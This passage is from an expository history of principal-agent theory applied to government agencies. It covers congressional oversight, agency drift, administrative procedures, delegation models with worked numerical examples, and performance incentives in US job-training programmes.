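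Critics soon objected in letters to the magazine *Regulation*, which had published the short account. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the study ignored the House of Representatives and looked mostly at one Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee had changed just as business lobbying was becoming more sophisticated and the public was losing faith in regulation, and either trend might have affected the FTC directly. Paul Chassy, a law professor, added that the subcommittee's new chairman had a low ADA score but a good record on consumer protection. He attributed the fall in price discrimination cases to the departure of an FTC chairman.

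Weingast and Moran replied that the commission's lawyers and economists did influence its choice of cases, but as constraints, just as the skills and wages of available workers affect how a company designs a factory that it still builds to make a profit. They also asked how the staff's professional habits, which change slowly, could explain a mix of cases that changed from year to year. Their reply is a good answer to the view that only the staff matter. It is less convincing against Katzmann's point about public opinion, which could have influenced both the subcommittee and the commission.

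Terry Moe, who had written the reply to Niskanen with Miller, published the fullest criticism of the theory in 1987. According to Wikisum's notes, he thought its proponents showed only how Congress might control agencies, and then assumed that it did. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they have little reason to correct an agency that departs from their wishes unless voters care about the issue. An agency may therefore be able to depart a long way from those wishes before anyone stops it, and the theory does not predict how far.

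Moe also doubted that the sanctions Congress was supposed to use were effective. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly will probably weaken enforcement further. New legislation is hard to pass, so agencies have little reason to fear the threat of it, and the president nominates the heads of agencies. The FTC's history seemed to support this last point. For years the commission had mainly provided jobs for politicians' supporters. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed much of the old staff and turned the commission into an active defender of consumers. Many members of Congress resisted because they did not want to lose the jobs.

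Moe thought the statistical results were spurious too. By then, Weingast and Moran had reworked them with a colleague, Randall Calvert. The original study still makes it hard to believe that the FTC ignored Congress, but it cannot separate the subcommittee's influence from the president's. An agency with multiple principals may follow one while appearing to obey another. Political scientists examined this problem more closely in later tests.

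### Police patrols and fire alarms

Weingast and Moran had said that Congress learns about agencies from its constituents. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, developed this into a general theory of monitoring that distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations themselves by reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies, visiting its offices or holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up ways for citizens and organised groups to discover violations and complain about them, such as public access to an agency's records or a right for affected people to challenge its decisions in court.

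A benefit manager who has one file in ten rechecked is using police-patrol oversight, while a right of appeal for refused claimants is a fire alarm. The rechecks cost the office money and mostly find nothing wrong. An appeal costs the office nothing until a claimant makes one, and the claimant does the work of finding the error.

McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms. In a later restatement, *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins explains that a patrol may discover a problem no voter cares about, and the time spent on it then wins no votes. A complaint shows that somebody cares, and the legislator who fixes the problem can take credit. Alarms also help when a statute is vague. If it requires only that claimants receive "prompt" decisions, a legislator reading files may not know whether six weeks is a violation until claimants start to protest. Legislators who seemed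 to neglect oversight could therefore have been making a sensible choice to use the method that took less of their time.

Relying on fire alarms is sensible for legislators, at least. Fire alarms work best for people who know that an agency has harmed them and have the means to complain. A trade association with lawyers in the capital will notice a change in a regulation within days, but a disabled claimant may not realise that the caseworker never opened the specialist's report. McCubbins wrote that members of Congress lose nothing politically when diffuse groups fail to take part, because such groups are unlikely to matter at elections.

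Congress also oversees agencies without waiting for complaints. Selin (2023) found in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that congressional oversight is much more frequent, and takes more forms, than scholars had thought.

### Drift that everyone can see

Fire-alarm oversight is useful only if somebody can correct the problem that the alarm reveals. McCubbins, the economist Roger Noll and Weingast, who sometimes published together as "McNollgast", began to examine this issue in 1987 and set it out more fully in 1989 in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*. They asked what happens when an agency departs from a statute and the politicians who passed it want to change the policy back.

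In a simple example, the House of Representatives wants a pollution rule with a strictness of 0, the Senate wants 4, the President 6 and the agency 10, and each prefers points closer to its own. The three politicians (treating each chamber as one person) compromise on a statute at 3. The agency then issues a rule at 6. Both chambers would rather return to 3, but the President will veto any bill that changes the rule because 6 is the President's ideal. The rule stays at 6 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto, which the model leaves out.

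The same is true of any rule between 0 and 6, because moving it in either direction would make the House or the President worse off. The agency has no reason to go further than 6. If it issued a rule at 10, all three politicians would agree to replace it, and the new law might fall anywhere between 2 and 6, depending on how they bargained. They would have no particular reason to settle on 3 again. McCubbins and colleagues emphasised that punishing an agency afterwards does not usually restore the original agreement.

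In this example, the House and Senate lose even though they know exactly what the agency has done, so a fire alarm would give them no new information. In Holmström's model, by contrast, perfect monitoring would remove the agency loss.

The President may have reason to accept protection even against drift that ends at 6, because the politicians may not know, when they pass the statute, who will run the agency. If its next head wants −5, the rule will move to 0 and the House will protect it. A risk-averse President who thinks that 0 and 6 are equally likely would rather be sure of 3, and so would a risk-averse House. The Senate prefers 3 to either 0 or 6.

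McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, later called this problem "agency drift" and distinguished it from "political drift", in which an elected official pushes the agency away from the agreement. If the agency had no views of its own but the President appointed a head who favoured 6, the rule would end up in the same place.

### Procedures as control in advance

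McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that because correction often fails, politicians try to prevent drift by regulating how agencies make decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs most US federal agencies, requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and explain the basis of the final version. Lawyers usually justify these steps as fair to the people affected. The three scholars thought the steps also helped politicians control policy without paying much attention to it. Other scholars have since applied this argument to the software that agencies use.

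In the pollution example, the agency must give notice, so it cannot present a rule at 6 as already settled. Companies that would have to pay for cleaner chimneys learn of the plan months ahead and can alert their representatives. Congress may then refuse to fund the new rule, which is easier than passing a law to reverse it. The agency and interested members of Congress also learn from the comments which groups object and how strongly. Preparing a detailed comment is expensive, so a group that submits one probably cares about the outcome.

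Courts enforce the requirements for evidence and reasons. A judge may strike down a rule at 6 if the agency cannot show how its evidence and the statute support it, and the President cannot veto the judgment. Even an agency that could win in court has to pay for studies and lawyers. Suppose each step away from 3 is worth 2 to the agency, and the cost of defending the rule is the square of its distance from 3. One step gains 2 and costs 1, two steps gain 4 and cost 4, and three steps gain 6 and cost 9. The agency will therefore stop at 4, although the President would have protected a rule at 6.

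This protection depends on judges who follow the statute. McNollgast recognised that courts also try to impose their own policies, and used this to explain the timing of the 1946 act. In 1940 most of President Roosevelt's supporters in Congress opposed a bill to place procedural limits on the agencies of the New Deal, his programme of economic reform, and he vetoed it. Six years later Democrats helped pass the Administrative Procedure Act without a recorded vote. By then Roosevelt was dead, his party expected to lose the presidency, and Democratic presidents had spent 13 years appointing judges. Procedures that made policy harder to change would now protect the New Deal from a Republican president.

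Politicians can also design procedures to favour particular groups, known in the theory as "stacking the deck". When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it required the commission to invite outsiders to write its safety standards but did not give it enough money to pay them. According to McCubbins, only groups willing to bear the cost themselves took part, and these were the groups with the most at stake.

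The legal scholar Michael Asimow accepted that some special procedures work like this but doubted that the ordinary ones do. In *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (1994), he said he knew of no trace of such a purpose in the legislative history of the 1946 act. That is weak evidence on its own, since politicians might not state such a purpose openly. His other objections are harder to answer. The groups that fought against a statute have the same right to comment as the groups that fought for it, and they may be better organised. And if somebody sounds an alarm ten years later, the current members of Congress respond, and they may not like the original agreement.

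Steven Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested the theory on a reform of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Congress had ordered a new fee schedule that would pay doctors more for services such as office visits and less for many operations. The agency that ran Medicare published its proposals and invited comments, as the law required. If this procedure favoured the groups Congress meant to help, the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors who stood to gain. Balla found that it was instead more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall.

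This is roughly what we would expect from Asimow's argument, because the comment period was open to everyone and doctors who stood to lose money had a strong reason to use it. One reform cannot show how the procedure works in general. Balla also cautioned that Congress may still have had considerable influence over the agency by other means. Congress had ordered the fee schedule that these physicians were trying to soften.

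## 1984 to 2007: political scientists test the assumptions

Terry Moe introduced many political scientists to the economists' model three years before he criticised the theory of congressional control. In *The New Economics of Organization*, Moe (1984) described democratic politics as a chain of principals and agents running from citizens to the most junior officials. But he warned that economists had developed the model for companies, and that government fits it badly in several ways.

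The owner of a company keeps whatever is left after costs. This gives the owner a reason to monitor the staff and a single figure to judge them by. Nobody keeps the surplus of a benefit agency, so a minister who cuts waste cannot keep the savings and may prefer to work on something that wins votes. The agency's results are also hard to combine into one measure. If it halves the waiting time but makes twice as many mistakes, no market price shows whether it has improved.

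Public managers also have little power over pay and dismissal. The retired doctor's contract paid 169 for success and 64 for failure, but a civil service that pays by grade and seniority could not offer her those terms, and it might find her hard to dismiss if she skimmed the files. Politicians have to rely on cruder tools, such as replacing the head of an agency or cutting its budget. And an agency usually has several masters, who may disagree about what it should do.

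These difficulties particularly affect the assumptions that there is one unified principal and that it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Over the next two decades, political scientists also examined most of the model's four other assumptions.

### Clean air enforcement under Reagan

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered an unusually clear test of control from above, because President Reagan took office in January 1981 wanting much less regulation than many of its staff did. According to EDGI's *EPA Under Siege* (2023), a history by a network of researchers who follow US environmental policy, the new administration broke up the Office of Enforcement, required a cost-benefit analysis of new rules, and appointed leaders with corporate ties, including Anne Gorsuch as head of the agency.

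Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, examined the agency's work between 1977 and 1985. According to Wikisum's student notes on the article, Wood used monthly figures for measuring air pollution and taking action against violators. The statistical method, a Box–Tiao model, estimates a series' ordinary pattern, such as how closely one month resembles the last, and then tests whether the series moved away from that pattern after a particular event.

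| Event | What obedient staff would have done | What happened to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981: Reagan takes office and begins replacing the agency's leaders | Reduce it | It jumped and stayed high for several months |
| October 1981: budget cuts approved by Congress take effect | Reduce it | It fell |
| March 1983: Gorsuch resigns under attack from Congress | Increase it | It jumped to its 1980 level and kept rising |

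The staff seem to have rushed to do as much as they could before the new leaders stopped them. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what its superiors want. Yearly figures would have hidden this, because when Wood added up the months, the high and low parts of 1981 partly cancelled out and the EPA appeared to comply.

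The second event is harder to interpret than the first. The staff may have given way because the budget showed that the president and Congress agreed, but an agency with fewer inspectors will carry out fewer inspections whatever its staff think of the president. Brian Cook challenged the study's design and tests in an exchange with Wood, *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (Cook and Wood, 1989). Wood measured what the agency did, not how clean the air became, so he did not test the model's first assumption, that the agent's action affects what the principal cares about.

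Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, extended the approach to seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments, a power the president shares with Congress, had the most influence, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

This finding may be compatible with the earlier study, in which new leaders failed to reduce enforcement for months, because the EPA was probably better able to resist them than most agencies. EPA enforcement also rose as soon as Gorsuch left in 1983, which fits the later finding. Staff may respond faster to a change of leadership when they like the change.

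Appointments can also weaken a president's control. Lewis (2011) argues that presidents often use them to reward supporters, and that filling an agency with political appointees can make it harder to direct. A campaign donor appointed to lead a benefit agency, with no experience running anything like it, may depend heavily on the officials the president wanted to control.

Wood and Waterman thought they had shown that politicians can control agencies. They thought scholars should next ask what makes control easier or harder. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, a later paper, reports little progress on this question, probably because answering it requires data on many things at once, including agencies' expertise, preferences, budgets and outside support.

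### Several masters

The EPA cut back when the President and Congress agreed on a smaller budget, and recovered when they fought over its leadership. Multiple principals can weaken control even if each is powerful.

An agency's principals may give it conflicting instructions. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013), an essay on the limits of the theory, gives the example of a police department whose mayor wants less crime while minority groups press it to avoid racial profiling and brutality. The department can defend whatever it does as following somebody's wishes.

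Rewards and penalties can also cancel out. Suppose a legislative committee wants thorough decisions on disability claims and the minister wants quick ones. By spending an extra day on each claim, the agency's director would gain 3 units of goodwill with the committee and lose 3 with the minister. The director then has no reason to add the day or to avoid it, and can do whatever suits the agency. A single principal who cared about both speed and thoroughness would decide which mattered more and reward that.

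Monitoring also suffers when principals are rivals. If an inquiry into unread medical reports costs 8 and is worth 6 to the committee and 6 to the minister, they would gain 4 between them by sharing the cost, but neither will pay for it alone. If it costs only 5, each is willing to pay, and they may hold two inquiries where one would do. One advantage of rival principals is that each has a reason to expose what the other would prefer to hide. For example, when Congress investigated Gorsuch's EPA, it was partly investigating the President's policy.

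Some agents also have power over their principals. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, Moe (2006) studied US public school teachers, who can vote and campaign in the elections that choose the authorities they work for. He found that teachers and their unions were active and influential in these elections, and so helped decide who their principals would be.

The assumption that everyone knows the game and acts rationally also looked doubtful. In *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, Bendor and Moe (1985) simulated a consumer protection agency, a legislature of 101 members, and two opposing interest groups, none of whom calculate a best strategy. Each legislator wants to be re-elected and takes a position on the agency's budget, from a 10 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase. A legislator who moved from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent last time and then became more secure electorally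 moves further in the same direction, and otherwise turns back. The middle position becomes the new budget. The agency also adjusts by trial and error. If it spent a larger share of its budget on enforcement last time and liked the result, it increases that share again.

The legislature in this model relies on a kind of fire alarm. It intervenes only if it raised the budget and then learns from the interest groups that enforcement fell, so its members can influence the agency without knowing its costs or working out an ideal contract.

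### When there is no agency problem

Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier argued in 1998 that scholars had wrongly treated as fixed the standard model's assumptions that the principal and agent want different things and that the agent knows more. They let the two sides' goals conflict or agree, and let each side know a little or a lot. Only one of the eight resulting combinations is the classic agency problem.

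| Who is well informed | If their goals conflict | If their goals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | The classic agency problem | The principal can safely leave the work to the agent |
| Both | Open disagreement, which they settle by bargaining or force | Cooperation, with little need for monitoring |
| Only the principal | The principal can give exact orders and see whether the agent obeys | The agent needs instruction more than incentives |
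| Neither | A quarrel about values, with little evidence on either side | Both may make the same mistake |

A benefit agency could move between these combinations over time. When a scheme begins, the minister and the caseworkers may both be unsure which medical tests predict whether a claimant can work. After a few years, the caseworkers will have learned from thousands of files, and any disagreement with the minister becomes a classic agency problem. If the minister then hires some experienced caseworkers as advisers, the disagreement remains, but the minister is better informed.

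The EPA in 1981 only partly fits the classic problem. Its goals conflicted with Reagan's, but its new leaders could presumably count the enforcement actions its staff were taking. They seem to have lacked a quick way to make the staff stop, and better monitoring would not have given them one.

### Whether officials shirk

In *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, Golden (2000) asks readers to imagine being a career official who has spent years enforcing pollution laws when a president with other priorities takes office. Golden also quotes the organisational theorist James March, who complained that scholars knew more about abstract agents than about real bureaucrats.

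In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates distinguished officials who do too little from officials who work against what their superiors want. An idle caseworker is shirking. A caseworker who quietly approves claims that the minister has ordered the office to refuse may be working very hard, but the minister would consider this sabotage.

Brehm and Gates used surveys of US federal employees, records from observers who accompanied police patrols, and evidence from social workers in North Carolina. Most of these officials appeared to work hard most of the time, and supervision explained little of the variation in their effort. Their colleagues' behavior and whether they found the work worthwhile mattered more. Brehm and Gates pointed out that supervisors have limited time for each subordinate. A new caseworker sees the manager for perhaps an hour a week but sits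 beside other caseworkers all day, and will learn from them whether people in that office read the specialist's report.

The evidence has obvious weaknesses. People rarely describe themselves as lazy in surveys, and a police officer with an observer in the car may behave better than usual. But if officials dislike effort as much as the standard model assumes, it is hard to explain why those on fixed pay work at all.

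If Brehm and Gates are right, a public manager should worry less about hidden action and more about hidden information, because whom the office hires and whom new recruits learn from matter a great deal. The American Interest similarly argues that governments must rely largely on officials' internalised standards and pride in their work. Later studies examined how this kind of motivation interacts with pay. But professional commitment does not always serve the principal. In 1981, EPA staff increased enforcement when Reagan would have preferred them to shirk.

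### The ally principle

Because officials' goals vary and rewards are weak, a principal might do best to choose an agent who already agrees with it. The ally principle is the prediction that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. It follows from a simple model in which the agent knows more than the principal. Foster and Warren, in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, attribute this classic model of delegation to a 1984 paper by Holmström.

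Suppose the legislature must decide how strict the medical test for disability benefit should be, on a scale where the present test is 0. The right test, from the legislature's point of view, depends on medical facts it does not know, and is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 (much more lenient) and 3 (much stricter). The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the test chosen and the right test.

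If the legislature decides alone, its best choice is 0, the average. Its expected loss is then the variance of the right test, *s*². With every value in the range equally likely, the variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12:

*s*² = 6² / 12 = 3.

The agency knows the facts but has a bias *b* towards strictness, so it always chooses a test *b* steps stricter than the legislature would want. The legislature's loss from full delegation is therefore *b*², whatever the facts turn out to be. Full delegation is better than deciding uninformed when

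*b*² < *s*², or *b* < √3 ≈ 1.73.

A more uncertain legislature can therefore tolerate a more biased agency. If the legislature knew that the right test lay between −1 and 1, the variance would be 1/3 and the largest tolerable bias only about 0.58.

It can also take an intermediate option and let the agency choose any test up to some maximum strictness. The best maximum in this example is 3 − *b*, so an agency with a bias of 1 should be free to choose any test up to 2. The agency will reach that limit whenever the right test is stricter than 1. In those cases the right test lies between 1 and 3, so a test of 2 is correct on average.

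| Agency's bias | Loss with full delegation | Best maximum strictness | Loss with that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The legislature loses 3 if it decides alone, so an agency with a bias of 2 is too biased for full delegation but still useful under a limit. The limit tightens as the bias grows. At a bias of 3, the agency would choose a test of 0 every time, so the legislature would do just as well to set the test at 0 itself.

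In practice the legislature may not know the agency's bias. Its expected loss from full delegation is then the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. An agency with an average bias of 1 and a variance of 2.25 would produce an expected loss of 3.25, which is worse than deciding alone. A strict agency whose bias is always 1.5 would produce a loss of only 2.25, so the legislature can do better with a predictable agency even when its average bias is larger.

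In 1995, Kathleen Bawn examined a related choice that legislators face when they set an agency's procedures. According to Wikisum's notes, procedures determine which outside groups the agency hears from, and so influence what it will want. Strict procedures make the agency's behaviour easier to predict but limit how much of its knowledge it can use. Legislators must therefore accept more uncertainty about either what the agency will do or whether the policy will work.

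Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, compared the discretion that Congress gave the executive in 257 important laws passed after the Second World War. They measured discretion as the share of each law's provisions that delegated authority, adjusted for the constraints attached. As the ally principle predicts, Congress gave less discretion when the president's party did not control it.

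Discretion also varied a great deal by subject. It was highest in laws from the committee on the armed forces, where the executive has much more expertise than Congress, and among the lowest in laws from the committee that writes taxes. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA decide what counted as the "best available control technology", while in 1973 Congress itself set the increase in social security benefits at 11 per cent. Expertise probably explains only part of this variation, since taxes are complicated too and legislators may have other reasons to keep control of them.

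### Officials who have to learn

The agency in the strictness example knows the facts from the start, but real officials have to spend years learning them. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty asked why officials would make that effort. In their model, officials are either zealots, who care about policy, or slackers, who do not. Expertise takes effort to acquire and is of little use in another job. Only zealots can gain from it, and only if the legislature gives them enough discretion to use it.

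This can reverse the advice to set a limit. Suppose the agency's director has a bias of 1 and cares about mistakes as much as the legislature does, although the two disagree about which test is right. Learning the facts would impose a loss of 2.8 on the director. With full discretion, knowing the facts would reduce the director's average loss by 3, so the director would learn them, and the legislature would lose only 1. With a maximum strictness of 2, the director could not always use the knowledge, so it would reduce the average loss by only about 2.56. The director would then stay ignorant and choose a test of 1, and the legislature would lose 4 on average. The limit looked like an improvement only because the model assumed that the director already knew the facts.

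Gailmard and Patty concluded that a legislature cannot expect its experts to be neutral. The officials who stay and become experts are those who care about the policy, and they expect some influence over it in return. Job security also encourages expertise because an official who may be dismissed after the next election has less reason to spend years learning. Moe had listed civil service protection among the obstacles to control, but a legislature may have to accept it, along with officials' influence over policy, to get expertise.

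This gloomy conclusion may go too far. An official could learn a subject out of curiosity or professional pride without wanting any particular policy. Brehm and Gates's evidence suggests that such motives are common, though it doesn't show how many officials would keep studying if their superiors ignored their advice.

### When a principal should choose an opponent

The ally principle can also fail when the agent's job is to check someone else. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject an agency's proposed regulation. The overseer sees only some of the agency's work, such as the written record, so the agency puts too much effort into that part and too little into the rest. A benefit agency that expects a judge to read its 400-page report on a new medical test may spend too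 little time talking to doctors about whether the test works.

If the main problem is that the agency does too little work, society benefits from an overseer who is more hostile to regulation than society is. The agency has to work harder to win approval, and the regulation improves. But an overseer who is too hostile will make the agency give up. If the main problem is that the agency wants the wrong policies, an overseer more hostile than society helps only by deterring the agency from regulating at all. Society would then do at least as well by either banning the regulation or abolishing the oversight.

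Independent central banks are the best-known case of governments choosing agents who disagree with them. Suppose a government gains 4 units for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what workers expected when they agreed their wages, because real wages fall and firms hire more people. It also loses half the square of the inflation rate. Once workers have agreed their wages, the government will choose inflation of 4 per cent, because going higher would add more to its losses than to its gains. But workers can foresee this and will ask for wages that allow for 4 per cent. Inflation then matches their expectations, so employment does not rise and the government loses 8 units.

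A promise of zero inflation would not help, because the workers know the government will be tempted to break it. The government can instead hand the decision to a central banker who values surprise inflation at only 1 per point. The banker will choose 1 per cent inflation, the workers will expect it, and the government will lose 0.5. If the government followed the ally principle and chose a banker who shared its preferences exactly, its loss would be 8 again.

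Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, argued that governments delegate for two reasons. When they want expertise or need to save time, they should choose an agent that shares their aims and keep control of it. When they want others to believe a long-term promise, they need an agent more like a trustee, which they cannot easily overrule. Gary Miller and Andrew Whitford extended this argument in *Above Politics* (2016). They thought that professional officials with real autonomy could reassure citizens and investors that politicians would not use the state for short-term gain. For example, a minister might be tempted to approve doubtful disability claims in marginal districts just before an election, but an independent agency could refuse.

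Independence also has drawbacks. A banker who cares very little about employment may do too little in a recession, and voters cannot easily remove an independent official whose judgement is poor. Independence works only if the government cannot take the power back at will. If a minister can dismiss the banker, the workers will take the minister's wishes into account.

Epstein and O'Halloran describe how Congress dealt with this problem in 1988, when it wanted to close some military bases. Members could not trust one another to choose fairly, since each would protect the base in their own district. Many Democrats, who held the majority, also distrusted the Defense Department because they thought an earlier round of closures had targeted their districts. Congress gave the choice to an independent commission and allowed no more than half of its staff to be former employees of the department.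 The defense secretary had to accept or reject the commission's list of closures as a whole. Congress could also reject it only as a whole, by passing a resolution that the president could veto. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House voted overwhelmingly to let the list stand.

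## 1991 to 2010: performance pay and targets in public services

Moe had noted in 1984 that public managers have little control over their staff's pay. For example, Besley and Ghatak (2006), in *Sorting with Motivated Agents*, cite a 1997 study in which only 12 per cent of US school districts used merit pay, and it came to around 2 per cent of base pay. Unions and civil service rules probably explain part of this. But in the 1990s economists began to argue that weak incentives might be the best choice for much public work, even when managers were free to offer strong ones.

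### The best share of output

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used a version of the hidden-action model in which the agent earns a fixed sum *f* plus a constant share *a* of measured output. Suppose the agent is a caseworker who makes an effort *e*. The office measures *e* plus a random amount with variance σ², because some months bring easier files than others. Effort costs the caseworker *ce*²/2, so each further unit is harder than the one before.

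The caseworker also dislikes uncertain pay. If luck follows a bell curve and the caseworker's aversion to risk, *r*, does not change with income, the uncertainty is as bad as a certain loss of *r*/2 times the variance of pay. That variance is *a*²σ², so on average the job is worth

*f* + *ae* − *ce*²/2 − *ra*²σ²/2

to the caseworker. One more unit of effort earns *a* and costs *ce*, so the caseworker will choose *e* = *a*/*c*.

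The fixed sum only moves money from the office to the caseworker. The office can therefore choose the share that makes their combined gain as large as possible, and then set *f* just high enough for the caseworker to accept. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the office, the combined gain is

*e* − *ce*²/2 − *ra*²σ²/2 = *a*/*c* − *a*²/(2*c*) − *ra*²σ²/2.

This is largest when its derivative with respect to *a* is zero:

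1/*c* − *a*/*c* − *ra*σ² = 0, so *a* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

With *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and σ² = 1, the best share is one third. If noisier measurement raises σ² to 4, the best share falls to one ninth. With σ² = 1, a caseworker who received the full value of the output would work three times as hard as one who received a third of it, but would dislike the risk so much that the combined gain would fall from 1/6 to −1/2. The best share also falls as *c* rises, because extra pay then produces less extra effort.

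Many schemes pay a bonus for reaching a threshold instead of a constant share. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a constant share is best if the agent can adjust its effort continuously and track results as they come in. Under a constant share, every claim a caseworker closes earns the same amount, but a caseworker who needs 50 closed claims for a bonus can relax after the fiftieth, or give up in a month when 50 is out of reach.

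### Speed and accuracy

The formula never gives a share of zero, however noisy the measurement, so it cannot explain why so many people earn a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom explained fixed wages by giving the agent in their model a second task.

Suppose the office can count how many claims a caseworker closes but cannot tell how many of the decisions are right. Each unit of effort added to speed takes *k* units from accuracy, and a unit of accuracy is worth *v* times as much as a unit of speed. An extra unit of speed is then really worth only 1 − *kv* to the office. With *c* = 1, the best share for speed becomes

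*a* = (1 − *kv*) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)).

The term 1 − *k*² appears because a caseworker who can take effort from accuracy responds more strongly to a bonus for speed. In the example with *r* = 2 and σ² = 1, the best share was one third. If *k* is ½ and accuracy matters as much as speed, the best share falls to one fifth. If accuracy matters twice as much, it is zero, even if the office can measure speed perfectly. These results assume that the caseworker makes some effort to be accurate without extra pay.

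In an extreme case, the caseworker is content to work six hours a day for a fixed wage and has no preference between tasks. The value of a day's work is the hours spent closing claims multiplied by the hours spent checking them. Under a fixed wage, the manager can ask for three hours of each and get a value of 9. If the office pays any bonus for closed claims, the caseworker will spend every hour closing them. Even if the bonus induces two extra hours of work, the day's value will be 8 × 0 = 0. A fixed wage is best here even if the caseworker does not mind risk. Few real caseworkers would stop checking altogether for a small bonus, but the office may still lose more in accuracy than it gains in speed.

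The model also implies that an office could put easily measured tasks into one job, with a bonus, and the rest into another, with a fixed wage. The office could also use rules in place of rewards. Holmström and Milgrom argued that a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should face tighter limits on personal business during office hours than a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to keep working.

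Their evidence came from private companies. For instance, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their restaurant's sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the business damages their own asset, so strong rewards for sales are less dangerous.

Avinash Dixit, an economist at Princeton, showed in the 1990s that multiple principals make incentives weaker still. Suppose *n* principals each offer the caseworker a separate share of the same output. Each receives only part of the benefit of extra effort but must compensate the caseworker for all of the extra risk. The shares then add up to

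1/(1 + *nrc*σ²),

which is what a single principal would offer someone *n* times as risk-averse. In the first example, a second principal cuts the total from one third to one fifth, and a third cuts it to one seventh. If the principals care about different tasks, each also has a reason to penalise success at the others' tasks, in order to draw effort towards its own. They would all do better to agree on one contract, but a legislature and a minister from rival parties may be unable to.

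### Counting trainees at the right moment

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 is one of the best-studied attempts to reward public offices for results. According to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), it gave more than 620 local training centres wide freedom to choose whom to train and how, and offered modest budget increases to those that performed well.

The programme was supposed to raise the earnings of poor people. To know whether a centre had done so, the Department of Labor needed to know what the centre's trainees would have earned without training. An experiment with a randomly chosen control group could estimate this, but one that covered just 16 centres took seven years and reportedly cost over $21 million. The department settled for a cheaper measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme. It compared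 this share with a standard adjusted for the local economy and the kinds of people the centre served.

Centres had some choice about when a trainee formally left. Under the previous programme, which tested similar measures without tying money to them, some had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact with them. The department now required centres to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days. Courty and Marschke found that centres timed removals within this limit to their advantage. They usually removed a trainee at once if she had a job. If she had none, they waited and removed her on the day she found one, or on the last day allowed if she didn't.

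Courty and Marschke report in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent, but the timing itself did not help anyone find work.

The threshold led to a second trick at the end of the year. Suppose a centre needs a rate of 60 per cent and has counted 100 trainees, but has not yet counted another 20 who have finished training and are unemployed.

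| Employed among the first 100 | How many of the 20 it counts this year | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | All 20 | 60% |
| 66 | 10, leaving 10 for next year | 60% |
| 55 | All 20, since the year is already lost | 46% |

Courty and Marschke found roughly this pattern. Centres doing very well or very badly removed their unemployed trainees sooner than centres close to the standard.

The practice seems to have affected training as well as the figures, so the department could not have solved the problem just by discounting the figures. The centres that did it most also produced smaller gains in earnings, and centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year. Courty and Marschke concluded that tracking dates took staff time away from training. The smaller earnings gains could also mean that badly run centres were both worse at training and keener to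 improve their figures, but the June effect is harder to explain that way.

In 1990 the department began to measure trainees' employment three months after they left. In a later survey, nine of eleven administrators said that their staff had started to track trainees during those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and staff pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month. All the administrators said they had no contact with trainees after that.

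The department also dropped a measure of cost, because officials thought it discouraged long courses. Centres then offered more classroom training in particular occupations, which the old measure had discouraged. This training was expensive and turned out to raise earnings less than the other main kinds. Courty and Marschke describe the history as trial and error, in which managers learn how to influence each new measure before its designers understand what the managers are doing.

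Centres could also improve their figures by admitting people who would probably have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming. How much harm this did is hard to tell, because the people most ready for work may also have gained the most from training. Courty, Kim and Marschke's *Curbing Creamskimming* found that caseworkers admitted more people from a group when the reward for serving that group rose. But Barnow and Smith's *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (2004) concluded that the system had done little to increase the effect of training on the people who received it.

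### Waiting for an operation in England

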